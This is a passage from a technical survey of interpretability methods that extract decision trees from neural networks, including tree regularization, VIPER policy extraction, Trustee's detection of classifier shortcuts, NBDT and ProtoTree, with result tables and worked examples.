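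| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.824 | 32.5 | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| Tree trained on the true labels | 0.851 | 76.2 | 0.867 | 59.2 |

On sepsis, the tiny network had a shorter total path length than the large network with a strong penalty, and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. The trees that the specialist examined came from training with that strong penalty. The penalty was more useful on speech, where a penalised network reached an AUC of 0.900 at a path length of 28, while no GRU without the penalty had a path length below 42. On HIV, a penalised network with 100 units beat the one with 5 on three of the four outcomes listed, with slightly shorter paths. Small differences in these tables mean little, since the results may come from single training runs.

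Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid of a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a fixed number of states, and a penalised GRU. The Markov model makes the basic prediction and the GRU corrects it. On speech, the hybrid had an AUC of 0.929 with a path length of 10. However, its tree describes only the correction, so a reader would also have to understand the Markov model's 25 states. The Markov model alone reached an AUC of 0.913.

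### A separate tree for each region

One small tree may not be enough for a complicated task. Doctors in intensive care, for example, don't expect the same rules to hold for surgical and cardiac patients. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, divided the inputs into regions in advance and penalised the network so that a small tree could approximate it within each region.

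Adding up the path lengths of all regions doesn't work well. Suppose new clients need a path length of 6 and existing clients a path length of 1. Cutting 6 to 5 lowers the sum by 1, but so does cutting 1 to 0, which gives every existing client the same answer. In the experiments, training often simplified the region that was already simple, and the complicated region stayed complicated.

Penalising only the region with the longest paths removes that incentive, but training took about nine times as many passes through the data, probably because two regions kept alternating as the most complicated one. The final version uses sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over a few of the regions with the longest paths. It gives regions with path lengths of 5.2, 5.0 and 2.0 weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

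The first test was an artificial problem with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points.

| Training | Accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 penalty | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional methods were given the places where the true boundary changed, which probably explains part of the gain. Regional trees also gave the best results at short path lengths on four standard data sets, although a clustering program chose the regions there. Wu and colleagues say it is essential for regions to match categories people understand, which clusters may not do.

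For the intensive-care data, doctors suggested regions based on the severity of organ failure or the type of care unit. For the HIV data, the regions were four levels of immune-cell count. In both cases, the regional penalty produced more accurate networks at short path lengths than the single-tree penalty did. The single-tree penalty often left networks close to the unpenalised one or reduced their accuracy without making them simpler.

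Fidelity averaged about 89%. On *Adult*, it was 91%, a little over halfway from the earlier 80% baseline to a perfect copy, if that baseline also holds for this network. The number of trees to read also grows quickly. The HIV model has 15 outcomes and four regions, so it needs 60 trees, though each may be easy to follow.

### Time, stability and size

Fitting trees and retraining the predictor make training slower. On speech, one pass through the training data took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,117 without. The sepsis figures were 2,015 and 822 seconds, a ratio of about two and a half, although Wu and colleagues state that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as an L2 penalty. Retraining the predictor only once every 25 passes cut the average time per pass on speech to 2,191 seconds. Regional trees need one predictor per region, and training five of them took about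 40 seconds on a task where an ordinary pass took 2.4 seconds.

Early results on stability were encouraging. With a strong penalty, seven of ten training runs on the artificial sequences produced trees with the same structure, and the other three were similar. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely. Later, in the regional paper, Wu and colleagues reported that even a single predictor was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often converged to different solutions.

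They reduced the problem in three ways. They generated extra training examples by mixing recent weight settings, which cut the predictor's average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They fixed the random choices inside the tree learner, which cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024. They also pruned branches that did not change the tree's answers. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies tree regularization to a network that predicts whether a power grid will remain stable, and it still reports severe overfitting when the predictor has too little data.

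Schaaf and colleagues avoided the predictor altogether. Their penalty combines two terms that a computer can calculate directly from the weights *W*ₗ of each layer:

Ω(*W*) = λ₁ Σₗ ‖*W*ₗ‖₁ + λₒ Σₗ ‖*W*ₗᵀ*W*ₗ − *I*‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term pushes each unit to depend on few inputs, so that its boundary lines up with a single-feature split. The second term pushes the units in a layer to differ from one another.

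For example, take two units that each have a weight for income and one for debts. If both have weights (1, 0), they duplicate each other, and both terms are 2. Weights of (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) reduce the second term to 0.04, but both units now mix the features, and the first term rises to 2.8. With weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit tests one feature, and the terms are 2 and 0, the lowest total of the three. Schaaf and colleagues report that the combined penalty produced simpler trees with higher fidelity than other penalties on several data sets.

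### Whether the network is still needed

Rudin argues for using the interpretable model directly, since a tree that copies the network almost perfectly could replace it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) respond in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that perfect fidelity is undesirable. They want the network to follow the tree on most inputs but depart from it on difficult ones that a small tree handles badly. They also report that penalised networks have a much higher AUC than trees of the same path length trained directly on the data.

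This comparison favours the network because it pairs the network's AUC with the extracted tree's path length. Someone who uses the tree gets the tree's accuracy. Suppose the two agree on 890 of 1,000 patients. Any advantage the network has in its yes/no decisions must come from the other 110, for whom the tree's explanation of the network is wrong. For those patients, a doctor can either follow the network without a valid explanation or follow the tree and lose the advantage. The more useful test, which Craven ran for TREPAN, compares the extracted tree's accuracy with that of a tree trained on the labels.

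There is a little evidence, from one HIV specialist's comparison of two trees, that the extracted tree is better in other ways. Both trees were for the same high-risk region, but one was extracted from a penalised network and the other was trained only on that region's data. The specialist preferred the extracted tree because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus.

### Networks that are already rules

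Another way to avoid the problem is to build a network whose weights translate directly into rules, so no separate model is needed to approximate it. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) describes a two-layer network of this kind, with a penalty on the number and length of the rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) covers several later designs, along with neural trees similar to the soft trees described earlier.

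*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. In this logic, "A and B" has the value max(0, A + B − 1), which is what a rectifier unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, both give 0.7. When every unit satisfies a certain condition, the whole network is a logical formula, so fidelity is perfect. Otherwise the formula is an approximation, and a similarity score measures how close it is.

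The evidence for tree regularization comes from small networks. The largest that Wu and colleagues tested had 54,700 weights, and they left inputs such as pixels to future work. Their predictor would be hard to scale up because it takes every weight of the network as an input. For an image classifier with 50 million weights, a predictor with 25 hidden units would need 1.25 billion weights.

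## Better sampling and the price of fidelity in tree size

Tree regularization changes the network, which an outside auditor cannot do. From 2017 several groups returned to querying a finished model, as TREPAN does, and tried to choose better inputs. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it queries the network about applicants who could not exist. On Craven's telephone task, it did better without any queries.

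### Sampling along each path

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extract a tree from any model that returns an output for a given input. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of points within which the features vary independently. The mixture can still capture dependence between features because the clouds lie in different places. For example, one cloud might hold applicants aged around 23 with about two years in their job, and another applicants aged around 50 with about twenty. Samples from this mixture will rarely include a 23-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

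The tree begins as a single leaf. For each leaf, the algorithm draws new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it, labels them with the model, and finds the split that most reduces Gini impurity, weighted by the share of inputs that reach the leaf. It then splits the leaf with the largest reduction and repeats until the tree reaches the requested size.

Drawing inputs that fit a path is difficult deep in the tree. The born-again trees of Breiman and Shang use rejection sampling, which draws from the whole distribution and discards every input that fails a test on the path. If one applicant in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 applicants there takes about a million draws. Bastani's group draws only from the part of the mixture that fits the path. Suppose the path requires an income above 50,000. The first cloud holds 60% of applicants and has an average income of 30,000, while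 the second holds 40% and has an average of 60,000. Both have a standard deviation of 10,000. About 2.3% of the first cloud and 84.1% of the second earn more than 50,000, which is 1.4% and 33.7% of all applicants. The algorithm therefore takes 4% of its draws from the first cloud and 96% from the second. It draws the income from the part of the chosen cloud above 50,000 and the other features from the cloud's usual distribution.

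Bastani and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the "exact greedy tree", the tree it would build with unlimited queries. With enough samples per node, the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on as large a share of inputs, and with a probability as close to 1, as the user wants. The proof assumes that the inputs have a bounded, continuous density and that no two splits tie exactly.

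This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the greedy tree may still approximate the model poorly. On XOR, for example, a greedy learner has no good first split even with unlimited queries. The theorem also concerns agreement on inputs from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real applicants, and it doesn't give the number of samples a user needs.

The number of samples needed per node can be large. Bastani's group extracted ten trees from a model that predicts diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. Two trees had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes with 2,000 samples per node, and at 67% with 20,000. So even with the larger sample, about a third of the tests depended on the random draws. For born-again trees, the rates of agreement were 22% and 25%.

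To measure what the extra queries add, the researchers compared their trees with CART trees trained on the model's outputs for the original training examples. The table gives fidelity as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect copy.

| Task | Examples | Source model | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
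| Dermatology | 366 | Network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |

The extra queries helped every time, but by more than 0.04 only once, on a data set of 97 patients, where a few cases can change the score. The researchers also plotted fidelity against tree size for the diabetes model and a controller for a balancing task. Their trees had higher fidelity than both CART's and the born-again trees at every size.

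### When fidelity hides the important mistakes

The cart-pole task shows a weakness of fidelity as a measure. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright, for a maximum reward of 200. In a shorter account of the same method, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compare two 31-node trees copied from a controller that earned the full reward. Their own tree matched the controller's action in 86.8% of states and earned 190.0 when it controlled the cart, while the CART tree matched in 83.8% of states and earned only 35.6. Fidelity gives every wrong push the same weight, although most do no harm and a few drop the pole.

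Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, which weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost. VIPER extracts trees from policies, meaning models that choose an action in every state of a game or machine. The network it copies is the expert. Recording the expert's games and fitting a tree to them works badly, because the expert visits only the states that good play leads to. After its first mistake, the tree may reach a state that appears nowhere in its training data. VIPER collects data for such states as well:

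1. Let the expert play, and record each state with the action it takes.
2. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states where mistakes are costly more often, and fit a tree with CART.
3. Let the tree play, and label each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
4. Add these states to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

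Letting the learner play and the expert correct it comes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER adds the weights in step 2. The weight of a state *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min_a *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward for taking action *a* now and following the expert afterwards, and *V*(*s*) is the total for following the expert from the start. The weight is therefore the price of the worst possible action.

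If the pole is tilting to the right, pushing right might earn 150 more points and pushing left only 5 before the pole falls, so the state has a weight of 145. When the pole is upright and still, pushing right earns 150 and pushing left 149, so the weight is 1. If 100 of 10,000 recorded states are like the first and the rest are like the second, those 100 make up 1% of the records but 59% of the training set. Without the weights, a tree could choose the wrong action in all 100 and drop the pole, yet still have 99% fidelity.

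With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the harm of a mistake. In the video game Pong, moving the paddle down might lose a point while moving it up and leaving it still are equally good. A tree that confuses the two harmless actions loses nothing, yet the state has a high weight. VIPER still uses a single weight per state because this lets it use CART unchanged.

The VIPER paper also proves that the reward a policy loses relative to the expert equals the total loss from its own actions in the states it visits. Its example is a corridor with a reward at each end. The expert walks left and steps down at the last moment to collect the larger reward. A policy that always goes left copies the expert in every state but one, misses the step down and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert in every state but one and earns almost as much. But the paper's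 performance guarantees require a kind of loss that trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic.

In Pong, the expert network takes the screen as input, while the tree receives a few numbers such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The highest score is 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
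| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On a version of cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect reward. Controlling a simulated running robot was much harder. The tree for that task had 9,757 nodes and got a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

### Proofs about the tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them. Each path is a short list of inequalities, so standard solvers can check every state at once, whereas the same checks on a network are slow or impossible.

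"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" reports three kinds of proof. One, for the Pong tree, calculates how much the numbers describing a state can all change at once without altering the tree's action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a program for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states on a comparable network and failed to finish the fifth in an hour.

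They then tried to prove that a controller never loses a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that it can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. After either repair, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

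The cart-pole proofs were weaker. One showed, using a simplified model of the physics, that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. Another showed that the system settles back to its goal from a small region around it, but only for a different tree, copied from a classical controller instead of a network. Neither the first tree nor the network it came from was stable in this sense, although both received perfect rewards.

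These proofs are useful only if the tree is the controller, because they guarantee nothing about the original network. The losing case in simplified Pong did not occur with the network, but the researchers could not rule out other cases in which the network would lose.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a deployed tree performs badly when it approximates the expert badly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER grows trees with many nodes. A person can't work through the rules that lead to an action in such a tree, even though a computer can list them. Researchers have extended VIPER in several directions, including to multi-agent games in *MAVIPER* (2022).

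### Shortcuts in network security

Trustee, introduced by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) in *AI/ML for Network Security*, uses extracted trees to check whether a classifier has learned the wrong thing. It works on any model and, unlike TREPAN, creates no synthetic inputs. It repeatedly samples the training data, labels the sample with the model, fits a CART tree to part of it, and tests the tree on the rest. When the tree and the model disagree on an input, Trustee adds another copy of that input to the pool, so the difficult cases appear more often in the data for later trees.

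Trustee runs for 50 rounds by default, keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, and prunes it to the *k* branches that classify the most inputs. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the other nine. When the researchers turned off this last step and ran Trustee 50 times on one classifier, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

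One network they examined separates ordinary internet traffic from traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection. It reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its inventors reported nearly perfect results. Trustee extracted a tree with three tests, each on one byte, that matched the network on every test case. The ordinary samples began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the same position held different information in the two groups. The tree relied on this difference, which had nothing to do with encryption. Its first test checked a byte that gave the protocol number in VPN samples and was part of a hardware address in ordinary ones.

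Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to values typical of ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every sample, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. When they altered the first 128 bytes, the score fell to 0.398, about as good as random guessing. The tree had perfect measured fidelity but was wrong about which bytes mattered to the network, like the tree that splits on postcode when the network uses income. It was still useful because it led the researchers to the headers, where the network had found several interchangeable shortcuts.

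In another case, a random forest had learned to detect Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The full extracted tree had 899 nodes, but its three largest branches were enough to show that the forest could identify every Heartbleed attack by the size of the server's largest reply. After Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. Both values were high because the connections in the training data had stayed open throughout the attack. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection promptly, and the forest detected none of them.

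A third classifier had an F1 score of 0.999 on its own data. The tree showed that the classifier relied on a counter in each packet whose value depended on where the packet came from. In that data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside. On real traffic from a university campus, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.282.

The researchers chose their seven cases because the code and data were public, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. Kumar and Thing (2024) have since applied Trustee, together with SHAP, to deep-learning intrusion detectors on two other attack datasets.

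### Finding a flaw and certifying a model

The Heartbleed tree kept only three branches of a much larger tree, but they were enough to expose the flaw. A single branch can suggest a test, which is then run on the model itself, so a misleading branch wastes only a few hours of the tester's time.

The diabetes model gave a similar result. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have acted to reduce their risk. The data supported this, since patients in this group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to help would have overlooked people who needed it. (The model was a poor one anyway, with an F1 score of 0.24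 against the true outcomes.)

Certification requires far more, because a claim such as "the network never uses gender" covers every input, and the network may violate it on the inputs where the tree and the network differ. Bastani's group extracted trees from ten random forests that predicted students' grades, with gender among the features. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, and the forests behind those seven predicted grades that differed between male and female students by 0.49 points out of 20 on average. In the other three forests the difference was 0.25, so their trees left out a smaller effect of gender.

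Perfect agreement in a test doesn't prove that a tree always matches its network either. A tree that disagrees with the network on 0.3% of applicants would still agree on all 1,000 test applicants about one time in twenty. Among a million applicants, it would make about 3,000 different decisions. The estimate also assumes that future applicants resemble the tested ones, which fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

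Jacobs and colleagues accept this limit. One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but a model can be unsound even if its tree reveals no shortcut.

### What extra fidelity costs

Larger trees copy a model more closely, but each improvement tends to require more nodes than the last. The table shows results for the same model at two tree sizes. The first and last rows measure fidelity, and the other two measure how well the tree performs in the model's place.

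| Source model | Measure | Smaller tree | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter networks (TREPAN) | Fidelity | 85.7% with about 24 symbols | 89.1% with 105.5 symbols |
| Cart-pole controller | Reward, at most 200 | 152.3 with 7 nodes | 190.0 with 31 nodes |
| Pong network (VIPER) | Score, at most 21 | 20 with 127 nodes | 21 with 769 nodes |
| Kitsune, a detector of unusual traffic (Trustee) | *R*² | 0.94 with 3 branches | 0.99 unpruned |

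Suppose a lending network approves everyone whose income exceeds twice their debts, and applicants are spread evenly over a rectangle with that slanted boundary as its diagonal. A tree can approximate the boundary by dividing incomes into equal strips and testing debts once within each. With *L* leaves, it disagrees with the network on a share of 1/(2*L*) of applicants, so 10 leaves give 95% fidelity, 50 give 99%, and 500 give 99.9%. If the network's rule also includes savings, the tree has to divide two features into strips, and halving the disagreement takes four times as many leaves instead of twice as many. A better arrangement of splits might need fewer leaves.

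*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) studied trees that hold a simple model, not just a constant, at each leaf, and found that fidelity rose with the number of leaves for every algorithm tested. Smooth interactions, in which the effect of one feature changes gradually with another, required very many leaves because each split can only cut a feature's range in two.

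*LIMEtree* (2020) gives a tree size that is always enough to copy a model with yes/no features exactly. A tree with one leaf for every combination of feature values reproduces any such model, and *d* features have 2^*d* combinations. Ten features therefore need at most 1,024 leaves, and twenty need at most about a million. Such a tree only lists the model's answer for every possible input, so a reader would learn little from it.

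### Learning from the network or from the labels

Few of these experiments compare the extracted tree with one of the same size trained on the true labels. In both 2017 papers, the extracted tree and the CART baseline learned from the model's outputs. The shorter paper also measured both trees against the true labels at 31 nodes. On wine-origin data, the extracted tree scored 0.925 and CART scored 0.890 when the source model was a random forest. When it was a neural network, the extracted tree scored 0.755 and CART scored 0.751. Because both trees learned from the model's outputs, these results show a benefit from extra queries but not from learning from the network instead of the true labels.

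Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, compared at equal depth, and the short rule sets from Hemker's group give a fairer test. Their results suggest that, on tabular data with named features, learning from the network usually improves accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

The network matters more in control, where no data set lists the correct action for each state. It acts as an expert that supplies those labels, and its estimates of future reward are used to identify which labels matter. In the VIPER paper, a method that trained a tree policy without an expert earned only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs. Better methods that also work without an expert, such as SYMPOL, have since matched expert-trained trees on cart-pole, though not on harder tasks.

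### Optimal trees and exact copies

Greedy learning wastes nodes, so a tree that closely matches the network may be larger than it needs to be. An optimal-tree algorithm searches for the best tree of a given size instead of choosing one split at a time. On XOR, it finds the four-leaf tree that a greedy learner misses, because it evaluates the first split together with the splits below it.

The search for the best tree grows quickly with depth. If a table offers 1,000 possible tests, a program can find the best tree of depth two by trying each test at the top and looking for the best test on each side, which takes about 2 million trials. Depth three takes 4 billion and depth four 8 trillion. Practical algorithms skip much of this work by discarding a top test once they can show that no tree beneath it could beat the best one so far. Such an algorithm would return the most faithful tree of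 a given size for the sample when applied to the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) review this kind of exact search in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They report that solvers for one common class of these problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, although scale remains an important difficulty. They also stress that many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features. When one of these models is a small tree, an exact search can find it without a network. For control problems, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, are still not the best for their size.

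A single tree can copy an ensemble of trees perfectly. The ensemble's thresholds cut the inputs into boxes, and its answer is the same throughout each box. Ten features with 20 thresholds each produce 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, boxes, so a tree of reasonable size has to merge many of them. Vidal and Schiffer published an algorithm for this in 2020. It doesn't work for neural networks, because their slanted boundaries don't follow such a grid.

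### Trees that software reads

A program may still be able to analyze a tree that is too large for a person to read. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a tree, which can be the model itself or a copy of another model. The tool turns each path into a set of linear inequalities. The user can add facts as further inequalities, such as that an applicant's age cannot decrease, and ask for the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision.

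The user doesn't have to specify every feature. In one example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room's temperature plus the warmth a heater adds is between 0 and 100 degrees. For a room at −10 degrees, REASONX can work out that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Similarly, a loan officer could ask which levels of debt would lead to approval for an applicant with a known income.

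Such a tool makes larger trees practical, since nobody has to read the whole tree, but its answers describe the network only where the tree is faithful. State and colleagues require high fidelity for using it on a copied model, and they note that each leaf has its own fidelity. A leaf that matches the network for 60% of its applicants lowers overall fidelity by less than one percentage point if it holds only 2% of all applicants. Answers from such a leaf especially need checking against the network.

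## Trees over visual concepts in image classifiers

A test on a single pixel doesn't usefully explain why a photograph was classified as it was, because the same object can appear anywhere in the frame. Researchers therefore tried building trees on features that a convolutional network computes. Each convolutional layer groups its shared weights into filters, also called kernels, and each filter outputs a grid called a feature map. A filter for beaks outputs a high value wherever a beak appears in the picture, so a tree could test whether there is a beak.

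### Filters as object parts

A filter in an ordinary network usually responds to a mixture of parts and textures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, therefore changed the network first. They replaced its last convolutional layer, added another, and retrained the network with a penalty on each new filter *f*:

Loss_*f* = −MI(*X*_*f*; *P*)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. *X*_*f* is the set of the filter's feature maps on different images. *P* is the set of possible locations for a part, including the case where the part is absent from the image. The penalty is low when each feature map has one peak or none, and high when a filter responds to a texture, such as feathers, in many places. This training uses no part labels.

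For any one image, the layers after the last convolutional layer act as a weighted sum, because each rectifier either passes on its total or blocks it. The score for "bird" is then approximately

*y* ≈ *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where *x*₁ is the average strength of the first filter in that image and *g*₁ is its weight for that image. The product *g*₁*x*₁ is the filter's contribution to the score. Another image switches on other rectifiers and has different weights.

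The tree groups images with similar weights. The method starts with one leaf for every training image of the category and repeatedly merges two of the nodes just below the root. Each merged node gets one set of weights over a few filters, chosen to reproduce the scores of its images. Merging stops when it no longer improves an objective that rewards separating the category from other images and penalises the number of nodes below the root. In a tree for birds, one node might cover standing birds, which the network recognises by their heads, and another flying birds, which it recognises by their wings.

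These nodes contain weighted sums instead of yes/no tests. To find the right node for a new image, the program first runs the network to get the image's weights, then compares them with those of each node. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) states that the tree is not designed for classification. Zhang and colleagues still measured its accuracy to see how much information it loses. The table gives averages over 30 animal categories for VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three other layers. The task was to distinguish one category from random pictures.

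| Level of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Overlap with the network's filter contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network itself | – | 96.7% | – |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 1.00 |

The second level is small enough to read and nearly as accurate as the network. With two classes, these accuracies imply a fidelity between 91.1% and 97.7%. The last column is 1 when the tree gives every filter the same contribution as the network does. It is only 0.23 at this level, so the tree describes the network's use of its filters rather poorly, even though it gets most answers right. The perfect score at the leaves is trivial, since each leaf holds the weights of a single image. Accuracy falls at deeper levels because the method fits the nodes only to pictures of the category.

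The tree also describes the altered network rather than the original, and the two may use different features. The filter penalty doesn't work with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers in ResNet and similar networks.

### A hierarchy of classes

Neural-backed decision trees classify images. *NBDT* builds the tree from the final layer of a network, which has one list of weights per class and multiplies each list by the image's features to get a score for that class. A clustering program joins the two most similar lists into a group, gives the group the average of its classes' weights, and repeats this until one group contains every class. These groups are the tree's inner nodes, so there are nine for ten classes and 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

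The tree converts the scores of the two branches at each node into probabilities and picks the leaf with the largest product of probabilities along its path. Suppose that for an image of a cat, the root gives "vehicle" 0.55 and "animal" 0.45. If no vehicle class then gets more than 0.5, the product for any vehicle is at most 0.275. If "cat" gets 0.95 on the animal side, its product is 0.43, so the tree correctly picks "cat" even though the root gave "vehicle" the higher probability.

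Most networks need further training before such a tree works well. The loss is

*L* = β × loss(network's output) + ω × loss(leaf probabilities)

where both terms are the usual logarithmic loss against the correct label. During training β falls and ω rises from zero, because early in training the class weights are still meaningless. The table gives accuracy on three sets of small photographs with the network ResNet18.

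| Model | 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 200 classes (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary training | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree built on that network | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree after training with the new loss | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Network after training with the new loss | not given | 76.96% | 66.55% |

After the extra training, the tree is about as accurate as the original network. On ImageNet, a tree built on a stronger network reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the network itself. *NBDT* gives no fidelity figures, but the second row implies that a tree built on the unaltered network can match its predictions on at most 86% of pictures when there are 100 classes and 81.4% when there are 200. An outside auditor can't retrain the network, so they would get this worse tree.

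Each class has exactly one leaf, so every picture that the tree calls a cat has the same path, such as "animal, mammal, cat". The only information the path adds to the prediction is the probabilities at each node. A group's weights are the averages of its classes' weights, so its score is the average of its classes' final scores. For example, the test "animal or vehicle" compares the average score of six animal classes with that of four vehicle classes. These probabilities can show where the network was undecided, but not what in the picture led to the scores.

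The user surveys in *NBDT* support this modest reading. In one survey, people saw explanations for three predictions and had to identify the incorrect prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's path and in 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. Random guessing would succeed in about 200. In another survey, people classified heavily blurred pictures with help from two models that always disagreed. They followed the tree in 52% of responses, though it was right in only 30% of cases. *NBDT* counts this as improved trust, but a doctor who relied that much on such a model would often make mistakes.

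### Comparing patches with prototypes

ProtoTree, by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, puts a visual test at each node. The convolutional layers of a ResNet50 turn a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by 256 numbers when the task is to identify birds. Every node stores a prototype, which is another list of 256 numbers. The program finds the patch closest to the prototype and sends the picture to the right with probability

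*p* = e^(−distance)

and to the left with probability 1 − *p*. A distance of 0.1 gives 0.90, meaning that the part is almost certainly present, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. A path might find a red chest and a black wing, find no black stripe near the eye, and end at "scarlet tanager".

During training the tree is soft and uses the same loss as the forests of Kontschieder and colleagues. Gradient descent adjusts the prototypes and convolutional layers together. As in those forests, a separate update rule sets the class probabilities at the leaves, because training them by gradient descent gave worse results.

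A tree of depth 9 for 200 bird species starts with 511 prototypes. After training, many leaves give nearly equal probability to every species, so Nauta and colleagues prune them and the nodes that become superfluous. Pruning reduces the number of prototypes to about 202 and hardly changes the accuracy. They then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so a reader can see it. The table gives accuracy, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

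| Model | Birds, 200 species | Cars, 196 types |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network in the comparison | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype method | 79.2% (2,000) | 86.1% (1,960) |
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% (202) | 86.6% (195) |
| Five ProtoTrees averaged | 87.2% (1,008) | 91.5% (977) |

A single tree is five to seven points less accurate than the best networks. Those are separately published models, so the gap doesn't isolate how much accuracy is lost by using a tree. The advantage over ProtoPNet may come partly from using a ResNet50, which was pretrained on pictures of plants and animals for the bird task, while ProtoPNet's figures are for the smaller ResNet34.

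Like Frosst and Hinton's trees, ProtoTree can answer from the most probable leaf alone. This gives the same answer as the soft tree on 99.9% of test images, using about eight tests per image on average. Nauta and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, but it compares the tree's single-leaf answers with its own soft answers, not with those of a source network. ProtoTree can also learn from the outputs of an already trained network, and fidelity to that network would then be worth measuring.

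### Rules over filters

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracts rules from a trained network without changing it. The method adds up the absolute values in each filter's feature map and counts the filter as "on" if the sum exceeds the filter's average total over the training images. A tree learner similar to C4.5 then predicts the network's class from these on-off values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The method was tested on VGG-16 networks that each distinguished three kinds of road scene, covering all ten combinations of three from five kinds.

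| Scenes | Network accuracy | Accuracy of the rules | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
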